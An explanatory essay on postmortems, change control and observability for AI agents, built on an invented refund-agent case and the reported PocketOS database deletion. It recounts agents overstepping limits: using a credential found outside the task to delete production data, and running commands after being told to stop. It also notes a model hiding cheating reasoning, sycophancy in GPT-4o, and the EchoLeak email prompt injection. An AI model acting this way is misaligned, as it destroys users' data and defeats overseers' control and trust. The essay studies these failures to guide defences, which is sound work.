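# Incident analysis, change control and observability for AI agents

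## The three practices and what an AI agent changes

Software operations teams use incident analysis, change control and observability to keep live systems working and to learn from failures. Incident analysis means working out which conditions produced a failure, usually in a written review called a postmortem. Change control is the set of rules by which a team reviews a change, tests it, releases it in stages and, if necessary, undoes it. Observability is how well engineers can work out a system's internal state from the records it emits. All three practices were developed for ordinary software, where programmers write down in advance what the system will do. In an AI agent, a language model completes a task by choosing actions that nobody specified beforehand and carrying them out through tools. With agents, teams use the three practices to deal with the harm that an agent causes.

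### DevOps and site reliability engineering

Companies used to divide the work between developers, who wrote software and wanted to launch it, and an operations team, which ran it and wanted it not to break. Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering describes how operations teams set up launch reviews, some with a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers responded by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which did not have to go through the review.

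DevOps, a contraction of "development" and "operations", was one answer to this quarrel. In *10 deploys per day*, an early conference talk on the idea, Allspaw and Hammond (2009) agreed with the operations side that change causes most outages. But they argued that a business needs change, so a team should make each change less risky instead of discouraging it. At the photo site Flickr, that meant small and frequent releases, one-step deployment, a log of who had deployed what and when, and switches in the code that could turn a new feature off. They also asked both sides to stop blaming each other, because people who are busy protecting themselves are not fixing the problem.

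Site reliability engineering (SRE) started at Google in 2003, when the company put Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, in charge of a production team of seven. He had the team write programs to do what administrators had done by hand. Manual work was expensive because the team had to grow with the traffic. Developers and operations teams also quarreled over launches. SRE teams deal with this by agreeing on a reliability target and letting developers release freely as long as failures stay within it. Google's *How SRE Relates to DevOps* describes DevOps as the wider philosophy and SRE as a job with specific practices that put much of that philosophy into effect. Both favor small changes, reliable ways of undoing them, and postmortems that punish nobody.

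The three practices also share a belief that outages often come from changes the team itself makes. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, attributes 37 percent of outages to the release of a new program version and another 31 percent to a new configuration. These figures come from one company and cover only the outages that somebody wrote up. Still, if two in three outages follow a change the team made, it makes sense to respond to an outage by asking what changed and trying to reverse it.

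### An ordinary outage

In an invented example, each of an online shop's checkout servers keeps a pool of open connections to the orders database. The database has been close to its limit, so an engineer lowers the maximum size of each pool from 100 connections to 10. Nothing goes wrong in the test environment, which has only a handful of users. At 14:02 the new value goes live on every server at once, because the shop releases code in stages but not configuration. By 14:05 customers' requests are queuing for a free connection and timing out.

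At 14:07 an automatic alert notifies the on-call engineer that more than 5 percent of checkouts have failed in the last two minutes. She declares an incident in the team's chat, then opens the trace of one failed checkout, a linked, time-ordered record of the steps in that request. The request waited thirty seconds for a database connection. The only change in the deployment log for the past hour is to the size of the connection pool. She restores the old value at 14:16, and by 14:19 checkouts succeed again. She has not yet worked out why the change did so much damage, but going back to an earlier version (a rollback) works without a diagnosis, provided that the earlier version behaves as it did before.

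Teams usually analyze an incident after they have mitigated it. In a survey of more than 50 engineering teams, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices* found much the same sequence nearly everywhere: detect, declare, mitigate, pause, analyze, review, and track the follow-up work. Many companies want the analysis within 36 to 48 hours. The article notes that teams that answer surveys about incidents are probably the ones that take incidents seriously. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists the events that call for a written postmortem, including any loss of data, a release that an engineer had to roll back, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person rather than an alert discovered the problem. The shop's outage qualifies because of the rollback.

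Such documents have a fairly standard layout. The left-hand column below lists the parts of Google's *Example Postmortem*, which covers a fictional outage of a Shakespeare search engine. The shop's team would fill them in roughly as shown.

| Part | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Summary and impact | Checkout failing for 14 minutes; about 2,300 failed orders |
| Timeline | 14:02 new value live; 14:05 first timeouts; 14:07 alert; 14:16 old value back; 14:19 normal service |
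| Trigger | Connection limit lowered from 100 to 10 |
| Causes | Configuration reaches all servers at once; test traffic too light to exhaust ten connections; no check on drastic values |
| Detection and resolution | Automatic alert after five minutes; rollback by the on-call engineer |
| Lessons | Went well: the deployment log pointed straight at the change. Went badly: nobody had tried the value under load. Lucky: it was not a sale day |
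| Action items | Release configuration to 5 percent of servers first (prevent; owner: head of the platform team). Add a one-step command for restoring configuration (mitigate; owner: the on-call engineer) |

Weak postmortems tend to fail in their action items. The *Postmortem Culture* chapter in Google's second book recommends giving each item an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state, and uses "make humans less error-prone" as an example of what not to write. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) adds that the plan has to address every contributing cause, with items that mitigate future incidents as well as items that prevent them. However, engineers at Honeycomb, an observability company, told The Pragmatic Engineer that they had stopped tracking action items from reviews because most were things the team was going to do anyway, and that they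 learned more by asking how the system had surprised them.

The three practices depend on each other in this story. The alert and the trace are observability. The deployment log and the stored older value are part of change control, and without them the engineer would have seen the symptom but had no way to fix it. The postmortem draws on both practices and closes the gap in change control that let configuration skip the staged release.

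### What an agent consists of

An agent could enter that story in two ways. It could help the on-call engineer by searching logs and proposing the rollback, or it could be the thing that broke. The two cases are easy to confuse because both are described in terms of agents, incidents, traces and root causes. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AgenticOps, the use of agents to maintain other systems, from AgentOps, the maintenance of the agents themselves. Incidents that agents cause belong under AgentOps. The boundary is not perfectly clean, because an agent used to fix outages can cause one and then becomes the system that needs fixing.

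Suppose the shop now deploys an agent to handle refund requests. The agent uses a large language model, rented from a provider, which takes in text and produces more text. The system prompt comes at the start of the input and contains the model's standing instructions: refund customers whose goods arrived damaged, up to $150, and pass anything larger to staff. The tools are functions that the model can call: search the orders, read the refund policy, issue a refund, send an email. Memory consists of the text of the current run and a store of notes from earlier cases that the agent can search. Permissions determine what the tools can access, which here is every order in the database. The harness is the ordinary program code that connects the model to the other parts.

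A run is a loop. The harness assembles the system prompt, the customer's message and any relevant notes, and sends them to the model. The model returns text, which may include a request to call a tool with certain arguments. The harness checks the request against the permissions, runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the harness hits a limit.

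Each part can fail in its own way. Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes models that confidently state falsehoods, tool calls with malformed arguments, searches that retrieve the wrong stored notes, and agents with more privileges than their task needs. Some harnesses keep only the most recent part of a long run, so an instruction given at the start can be lost.

### The refund agent goes wrong

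Over one weekend the shop's agent handles about 1,900 requests and sends 46 refunds to people who never asked for one. The pattern is the same each time. A customer writes in about a broken kettle, and the agent searches the orders by surname, finds orders from two customers, and refunds the wrong customer.

No alert goes off. Every tool call succeeded at normal speed, and the agent emailed each customer who had complained to confirm that the money was on its way. On Monday one of them writes again to ask where the money is, and a staff member looks up the order.

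The on-call engineer starts as she did before. The traces are there and easy to read. They show that the agent searched by surname, got two results, issued a refund and sent an email. She then checks the deployment log and finds that the team's last release was nineteen days ago, so there is no recent change to reverse. She switches off the refund tool, which stops the damage. When she reruns one of the 46 requests against a copy of the orders database, the agent searches by email address and picks the right order. She tries it twenty times, and the agent gets it wrong once.

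Much of the postmortem is still easy to write. The team knows the impact, 46 payments worth about $2,900, and can reconstruct the timeline to the second. It can also name an ordinary software cause. The refund tool accepts any order number, and no code checks that the order belongs to the person asking. Adding that check is a routine action item, and it would have prevented all 46 payments. The hard parts are filling in the row marked "trigger" and knowing whether any further repair has worked.

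### Four differences

In the checkout outage, an engineer could point to the number 10 in a file, but **no line of code contains the agent's decision** to search by surname. The system prompt does not mention surnames, and the harness only ran the search that the model requested. The choice came from how the model processed that particular text on that occasion. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an expenses agent files a sightseeing tour under conference activities and reimburses it. A reviewer could read every line of such a system and find nothing to object to. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) write in *The CASE Framework* that with conventional automation "certifying the artifact certifies the behavior", and that with agents it no longer does. This slightly overstates the case for conventional automation, since the shop had tested its connection limit and still had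 the outage, but the contrast is broadly right. The team can add a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to search by email address. This would probably reduce the rate of wrong searches, but to enforce the rule the team would have to write it into the harness or the tool.

**The run may not repeat.** Models commonly pick each word partly at random, and runs can vary for other reasons too. Engineers usually show that a repair works by reproducing the failure, applying the repair and checking that the failure is gone. Here the failure appears in perhaps one run out of twenty. If that is the true rate and the runs are independent, ten runs will all be clean with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, even without a repair. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, the engineer needs 59 runs. Ordinary programs have intermittent faults too, typically when the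 result depends on which of two operations finishes first, but with an agent any decision may be intermittent.

Another difference is that **the agent's behavior can change without a release by its deployer**, which could explain the empty deployment log. The shop's team identifies several possible causes. The provider may have updated the model without changing its name. On Thursday, another team changed the order in which the search tool lists its results, which was harmless for the people who use the same search. On Friday, after a search by email address timed out, the agent saved a note to its memory that searching by surname is faster. Any of these could have changed the agent's behavior, and none of them appears in its deployment log.

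Ordinary software also fails because of changes its operators didn't make, though less often. In Google's count of outage triggers, changes at a service provider account for 5 percent and changes in user behavior for 9 percent. But an agent takes in far more of its surroundings as text, and all of that text affects what it does next. The team can test its guess about the note by deleting the note and rerunning the request, which takes about 59 runs per guess.

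Finally, **the agent takes actions that a rollback does not undo**. Restoring the old connection limit fixed the checkout, though it did not recover the lost orders. Deleting the note from the agent's memory, or going back to an older system prompt, does not recover the shop's money from the 46 strangers who have it or correct the false email that 46 customers received.

This is not unique to agents. The real incident in Google's second chapter on postmortems began when somebody ran automation for retiring a rack of servers twice on the same rack. The second time, the list of machines to retire came back empty, and a bug made the program treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that class worldwide, and Google needed two days to reinstall them. But the erasing was a known, dangerous step in a fixed procedure, so the engineers could later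 add sanity checks around it. The refund agent decides for itself when to use its irreversible tools, and on whom.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how much repair after the fact can achieve. They gave an agent 32 tasks, including order processing much like the shop's, and ran each task three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted a fault, for instance by making the agent select the wrong order or skip the policy check. Every update to an order left a permanent audit record. Without help, the agent ended in the correct state in 25 percent of runs, the same share that had no planted fault. When the researchers told it at the end that it had failed and let it try a repair, the figure rose to 99 percent. The share of runs without an unsafe operation stayed at 50 percent, because correcting the final state of an order does not erase the agent's earlier change to the wrong one.

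Monitoring that could interrupt the agent mid-run raised that share to 87.5 percent. The monitor caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms, but it would probably do worse on live traffic, where faults are not planted. In the remaining failures, the agent had taken an irreversible action before the monitor's next checkpoint.

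## Blamelessness and whether it applies to an agent

The shop's postmortem on its checkout outage records that someone lowered the connection limit from 100 to 10, but not who. Teams that follow Google's practice usually leave the name out on purpose. They call this a blameless postmortem because they use it to find the conditions behind an incident, not to punish the people involved. With the refund agent, the same team has to write that the agent picked the wrong customer, because no person did. Whether the agent should get the same treatment as the engineer depends on why teams stopped blaming engineers.

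### The argument for reviewing people without blame

The best-known version of the argument in software is *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*, a 2012 post by John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy and had earlier given the Flickr talk with Hammond. He reposted it on his own blog, Kitchen Soap (2013), while preparing a course for the people who lead Etsy's reviews. Allspaw considered failure in complex systems inevitable, so the question was what a company should do about an engineer whose action triggered one.

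His answer rests partly on the claim that people who expect punishment keep quiet. Matkosoric's notes on the post reproduce the cycle Allspaw described. A manager punishes or shames an engineer for an outage. Engineers trust management less and start leaving out details that could get them in trouble. Management then knows less about how the work really gets done, and engineers hear less about latent conditions, which are weaknesses in the system that haven't yet caused harm. This leads to more errors and more punishment.

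At the shop, only the engineer who chose 10 can explain why 10 looked safe. Perhaps he had watched the test environment for a week and never seen it open more than six connections. No log contains that explanation, which would be worth knowing because it points to the test environment. Etsy tried to learn such details by promising not to punish engineers for describing what they had done, expected and assumed. In Quartz's *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Chad Dickerson, then Etsy's chief executive, describes engineers who emailed the whole company about their own mistakes so that nobody would repeat them.

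Allspaw also relied on the idea that people usually act sensibly given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention is at the time, even if their actions look foolish afterwards. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls this local rationality in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, explained in *How Complex Systems Fail* why reviewers tend to miss this. Knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look much plainer to them than they did to anyone on the spot. When Etsy (2016) published a guide for people who lead reviews, Allspaw used the researchers' name for this approach, the "New View" of human error. Google's rule for writing postmortems is to assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had.

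If both claims hold, reviewers should look for the conditions that led to the mistake rather than for someone to blame. Whatever made 10 look safe to one competent engineer will make it look safe to the next, so firing him fixes nothing. 404 Tech Support, summarizing Allspaw, observes that a company can't replace its error-prone humans with the latest model of human that makes no errors. Google's chapter similarly says that you can't "fix" people, but you can fix systems and processes. Neither remark is obviously true of an AI agent, because a company can replace the agent's model with a newer one.

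The evidence that blamelessness works is mostly testimony. Google reports from its own experience that a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable. This is hard to measure from outside, because a company that stops punishing people will hear about more incidents, so its incident count may rise even as its systems improve.

Allspaw's "just culture" tries to "balance safety and accountability", in a line quoted in *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism*. Accountability here mostly means that the person explains what happened and helps to prevent a repeat, which Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* describes as forward-looking. But blamelessness has a limit, and a just culture still allows a company to discipline recklessness. To tell recklessness from error, the psychologist James Reason proposed asking whether the person knowingly broke a safety rule, if so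 whether the rule was available, intelligible and workable, and whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same thing (the "substitution test"). An engineer who breaks an unworkable rule has exposed a bad rule, but one who breaks a workable rule, knowing the danger, may deserve a sanction. Dekker is wary of such schemes because where the line falls tends to depend on who draws it.

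### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day.

The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It needed an API token to do this, a string of characters that authorizes a program to give Railway commands. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and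 removing web domains, and he wrote that he had no idea it also authorized everything else. The agent sent one request naming the volume to delete, and Railway's API required no confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups were apparently gone too. Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume deletes them. The newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

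Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway four days after the deletion, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed the token and the single call, and added that anyone who deleted a volume by hand in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway had already built the delay, and Abdelwahab had described its code in an engineering post before the incident, but the older API endpoint that the agent called didn't use the delay.

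Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that they have no scopes and that each is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or to one project and environment. He says PocketOS's token covered the whole account because the steps for creating one didn't make the choice clear. But Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and Abdelwahab lists nothing like that apart from a scheme for third-party apps. If the domains were production domains, even the narrowest ordinary token might have let the agent delete the production volume.

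Accounts differ on what the agent had been asked to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", which would make the deletion a failed attempt at something a person wanted. Crane's post mentions no such command, and Abdelwahab wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Business Today also prints the agent's reply to Crane, which includes the words "you never asked me to delete anything". Business Today gives no source for the command, so Crane's version is better supported. But his post includes neither the prompt nor the trace, so outsiders can't check his account.

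The accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they describe different days. The Indian Express's *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported a partial backup and persistent gaps, which was Crane's position on Saturday. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab explained that the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. For more than 30 hours before the restoration, Railway couldn't tell its customer whether recovery was possible.

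### Does an agent have anything to fear?

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote several paragraphs blaming itself, though how much they are worth as evidence is a separate question. An agent has no job to lose or colleagues to face. Its harness can also record every input and tool call, so reviewers depend much less on its cooperation than on an engineer's. These differences seem to remove the main practical reason for not blaming it.

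Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others, and the penalties can have some of the effects that fear of blame has on people. In one experiment, a model that researchers penalized for reasoning about cheating learned to hide the reasoning and went on cheating. A harsh postmortem has no such effect by itself, but it could if a developer uses incident records as training data. If the developer penalizes an agent for admitting a deletion as well as for the deletion itself, the agent may delete just as often but admit it less. It would be better to penalize only the deletion, though that may be hard when both are in the same run.

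The people and companies around the agent, however, have much to fear. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted. Cooper's early reply to him, that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", was the kind of candid remark company lawyers discourage. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time it reported the recovery, and their reasons are unknown. But those two companies were probably best placed to explain why the agent chose to delete a volume, so Allspaw's worry about silence applies to them as much as to a nervous engineer.

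### What the agent had to go on

Judging whether an agent's action was "sensible given what it knew" means examining its permissions and its context, the text that the model receives at each step. In some ways this is easier than judging a person's action, because a harness can store the exact text, while nobody can recover exactly what an engineer had in mind. At PocketOS, a reviewer would search that text for anything that tied the volume's identifier to production. If nothing did, a person reading the same text might have made the same guess, that a deletion requested during staging work would affect only staging. If an earlier tool result had labelled the volume "production", the reviewer would have to ask why the model did not take that label into account.

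Information the agent could easily have looked up counts too. The agent later wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. Reading a few pages takes an agent very little effort, so "it wasn't in the context" is a weaker excuse than "the engineer didn't know".

When a competent engineer does something strange, her colleagues presume that it made sense to her, because they have similar training and know roughly how people think. Reviewers also can't rely on that presumption with a model, which may do things that no competent engineer would do with the same information. Deleting storage to fix a credential problem is a less clear example of this than it seems, because engineers often throw away and rebuild staging systems.

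The substitution test is more useful for agents than for people because a team can actually run it. When an engineer made the decision, the team can only imagine whether somebody else would have done the same. But it can give an agent's recorded context to the same model fifty times, then to other models, with the delete command disabled. It can also show the context to a few engineers. If most of the models and engineers choose the delete command, the context is probably at fault. If only the original model does, the team has learned something about that model.

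### When an agent breaks a rule it has acknowledged

Google's assumption of good intentions is usually true of engineers, and it keeps them talking even when it is false. An agent will answer questions whether or not anyone assumes it had good intentions, so the assumption is useful only if it is true, which is doubtful when an agent acts against an explicit instruction.

Crane presents PocketOS as a case of this kind because the agent quoted back to him a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". But git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a volume through Railway's API isn't a git command. Although a careful engineer would have inferred that the rule's purpose covered the deletion too, it is hard to call this a knowing breach on Reason's questions. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which isn't very workable because people who guess wrong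 often believe that they know. That instruction belongs with Google's "make humans less error-prone".

Crane's post also describes a clearer case, from December 2025. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. According to Crane, it deleted files and terminated processes, and a member of Cursor's team attributed the incident to "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". Plan Mode is meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan.

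The Cursor explanation treats the agent's disobedience as one more design condition. Models sometimes ignore instructions, just as disks sometimes fail, and a sound system allows for it. Crane takes this view when he writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the real limits belong in the API and the tokens. This view has three practical advantages. A command that the harness blocks stays blocked whichever model is running. Reviewers don't have to decide what an agent "intended", for which there is no agreed method. And a deployer can act on the finding at once, whereas it can't retrain somebody else's model.

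This approach gives the same finding for an agent that misread the instruction and an agent that registered it and carried on, though these may need different repairs. A box that says "type DELETE to confirm" works on people because it interrupts a slip, but an agent that has settled on deletion can type DELETE. Crane evidently saw this, since he asked for confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent". A team can't tell which sort of barrier it needs without knowing something about how the agent behaves when it meets one.

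There is a case for recording the agent's disposition, its tendency to act in a certain way, as a finding in its own right. The reasons for not doing this with people apply only weakly to agents. A developer can retrain a model, and a deployer can switch to another. Unlike engineers, all copies of a model version share the same tendencies, so one incident at a small company is evidence about thousands of other deployments.

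Blaming the agent risks repeating the "bad apple" explanation in technical terms. A finding that the agent "went rogue" ends the inquiry just as "human error" used to. Abdelwahab's remark that a "next word predictor" will do what next word predictors do has the same effect, and it would explain a correct action equally well. Switching models is not a dependable fix either, since Crane said he was already running the best one on the market.

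On balance, a review should include both entries but keep them separate, because different companies have to act on them. The deployer should design its limits as if the disposition will never improve. The review should give the developer a testable description without adjectives, such as "ran commands after acknowledging an instruction to stop, in 4 of 50 reruns".

### Who blamed whom

Within days of the deletion, almost everyone connected with PocketOS had been blamed in part. Crane criticized Cursor for guardrails that failed and Railway, more severely, for its architecture. He called for five reforms, all by vendors, and left the question of the model to a later post. Cooper told ABC News that this was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, though he also said that Railway's endpoint had lacked the delay. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*,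 a thread that the customer sungkhum opened on Railway's forum, another customer thought people would be fine if they didn't keep "your prod API key in a random file". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributed the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. The headline in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, attributes the deletion to the agent, which also blamed itself.

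Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply to critics who said he had given the agent too much access: "Didn't give it access, it found it." He and his critics are both right. Nobody gave the agent the token, but an agent that can read a developer's files can use every credential in them, so PocketOS had granted the access without realizing it.

Railway did more than the others to repair its part. By 1 May, it had announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too. But it had already been warned in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, where another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied, accurately, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the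 dashboard. That reply described the exact gap that affected PocketOS, and a good review would examine why the thread didn't lead to a change.

### A blameless finding for PocketOS

Such a review might begin: "On 24 April 2026 a coding agent working on a staging task deleted the volume that held PocketOS's production database. It used a token that PocketOS had created for managing domains but that also authorized deletions. Rental companies were without three months of data for about two days." It would then list the contributing factors, which are the conditions that made the incident more likely or more severe.

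| Contributing factor | Who could change it | Repair announced by early May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An account-wide token lay in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS; Railway, whose token page didn't make the scopes clear | Railway said it would look again at the page |
| The API deleted volumes at once, although the dashboard allowed 48 hours | Railway | 48-hour delay in both |
| The backups became unavailable along with the volume | Railway; PocketOS, by keeping a recent copy elsewhere | Railway delays the deletion of backups too |
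| A similar loss on 13 April led to no change in the API | Railway | None on how it handles such reports |
| The rules against destructive actions were text for the model to follow, and nothing else stopped the call | Anysphere; PocketOS | None |
| The model chose deletion and didn't ask | Anthropic; Anysphere | None; nobody has published how often it does this |
| For more than 30 hours Railway couldn't say whether recovery was possible | Railway | None |

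Delaying deletions in the API is the most valuable repair on the list. If the delay had been in place on 24 April, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion and opened as usual on Saturday, and the incident would have been closer to a near miss, an event that could have done harm but didn't. The delay works even if the model doesn't improve. Abdelwahab's claim that the issue "can't happen moving forward" is fair if the issue is the permanent loss of a Railway volume in one call. The claim doesn't cover an agent that finds an over-broad token for another company's service, so the row about the model's choice has to stay.

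### The person who approved it

A review that excuses the agent can easily end up blaming the nearest person instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had little control over it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts faulted the operators, who wrongly believed that a relief valve was closed. The light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

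Approval prompts can leave an office worker blamed for mistakes she had little chance of catching. Suppose the shop responds to its 46 wrong refunds by having a staff member approve every refund. She gets through 400 requests in two hours, or 18 seconds each, on a screen that shows the order number and the amount but not the name of the person who complained. When she approves a refund to the wrong customer, the log records her name. "Staff member approved incorrect refund" would be accurate but useless as a finding. The reviewer should ask what the screen showed, how long she had, how many requests she had ever turned down, and whether a colleague would have caught the mistake. If nobody could have caught it, the approval step moved responsibility from the shop to her without adding a safeguard.

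ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. His own post doesn't mention this, so it may be wrong. If it is right, he had nine seconds to react and no control that would have helped. Outsiders often blame the nearest human anyway. In September 2026, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* reported that an agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and commenters on Reddit said that the user deserved it. Blaming a person can also be convenient for companies. Amazon attributed an outage to an engineer's access settings after reports had pointed to its coding agent Kiro.

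An operator can be reckless, for example by turning off every confirmation to save time on a machine they know holds production credentials, when the company has a workable rule against it. By his own account, Crane didn't know what the token could do, so his handling of it doesn't meet that standard, though he would have less excuse for storing another one now that he knows.

The opposite objection is that "the AI did it" lets companies off. Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" makes Railway look like a bystander, and Crane's title does much the same for PocketOS. This is a good objection to reports in which only the agent does anything. It is a weaker objection to blamelessness, which protects employees who give an honest account and was never meant to release their employer from paying for damage or making repairs. Findings that describe an agent's action should also name whoever made it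 possible, which would answer most of the objection. In this case, the findings would state that the agent deleted the volume, that PocketOS kept an account-wide token where the agent could read it, and that Railway's API let that token delete production data without delay.

Getting all the parties into one review is harder when they belong to different companies. Within a single company, management can order everyone to take part and can pay for every repair. The PocketOS deletion involved four companies, none of which could give orders to the others. Unless a contract or a legal reporting duty requires more, each company will tend to explain only its own part. Railway explained its API, and Crane explained what Railway and Cursor had done to him, but neither could explain why the model had treated deletion as a repair.

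## Finding causes when a run may not repeat

The finding for PocketOS lists seven contributing factors and no root cause, though many companies would have insisted on one. Traditionally, a root cause is the condition at the start of the chain of events, and removing it should prevent the incident from happening again. The best-known way to look for it is the "five whys", a method from Toyota's factories. A team asks why the failure happened, then asks why about each answer until it reaches something it can fix.

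### One root cause or several contributing factors

The five whys can lead two competent engineers to different causes, both of them correct. In the shop's checkout outage, one might ask why nobody had noticed that ten connections were too few, and end at the light traffic in the test environment. The other might ask why the new value reached every server at once, and end at the release process. Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that this is normal, because a serious failure needs several faults at once and no single one is enough. He thought people single out one fault mostly because they want something definite to blame. Allspaw similarly described the conditions behind an outage as each necessary but sufficient only together.

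The practical argument for the other side is that a team with a week for repairs needs to know which factor matters most, and a list of seven factors doesn't show that. Regulators also use the older term, "root cause". Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents without explaining how to do one. The two views may be closer than they sound, since Google's example postmortem has a heading for root causes, in the plural.

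Sometimes a developer knows every change it made and still can't trace a failure to any one of them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI suspected several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, and thought the combination might have caused the problem.

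Agents add another reason to prefer contributing factors, because a condition can make an agent's mistake more likely without making it certain. Lowering the connection limit to 10 made the checkout outage almost certain once customers arrived, but the note in the refund agent's memory, which recommends searching by surname, may only have raised the chance of a surname search from one in a thousand to one in twenty. A condition like that is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, so it fails the traditional test for a cause. It is still clearly a contributing factor, and a team can try to measure how much more likely it made the incident.

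### System, context and cognition

Ezell and colleagues offer a three-category framework for deciding which factors to consider. They adapted it from aviation, where investigators use a scheme that runs from an organization's general practices down to the pilot's unsafe act.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across tasks. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the harness (which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding). Contextual factors belong to a particular deployment or run, such as the task definition, the tools and the available information. In one example from Ezell and colleagues, a support agent usually looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. When the order system limits how often the agent can call it, the agent gives generic advice instead.

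Cognitive errors are the closest to the incident. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and any of the four could explain a refund to the wrong customer:

- **Observation:** the agent overlooks the second customer in the search results.
- **Understanding:** the agent registers both customers but treats them as the same person.
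- **Decision-making:** the agent's reasoning recognizes that there are two customers, but it refunds one of them without asking which is right.
- **Action execution:** the agent settles on the right order and then passes the wrong order number to the refund tool.

All four produce the same refund, but they suggest different repairs. A clearer layout of the search results might fix the first but not help with the third. The labels describe flaws in an agent's behavior, and Ezell and colleagues say they don't assume a human-like mind behind them.

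The framework also connects each category to the records that could confirm or rule it out.

| Category | Possible factor in the shop's case | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The system prompt doesn't explain how to identify a customer | System prompt, harness logs, design documents, change logs |
| Contextual | The memory note; the new order of search results; a refund tool that accepts any order number | Customer's message, text from outside sources, tool versions, permissions, tool errors and state |
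| Cognitive | One of the four errors above | Reasoning text, model outputs and tool calls, with timestamps |

To reconstruct the run, investigators also need the exact model version, the settings that control its randomness, and access to the model itself. Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report should include the version, the settings and a redacted log by default, while the companies keep the full logs in case an investigator asks for them. This works only if the logs still exist. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt for no storage. If a customer notices a wrong refund on a bank statement six weeks later, there may be no record of what the agent had in its context.

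The framework only produces hypotheses. It can remind the shop's team to check the memory store, but it can't show that the note made any difference. Ezell and colleagues also admit that the boundaries between its categories are loose. For example, a badly chosen training reward is part of the system, but it also defines the task. They advise putting each factor in the category that best helps people find a fix.

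### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot's model to reveal private information, even if the user didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

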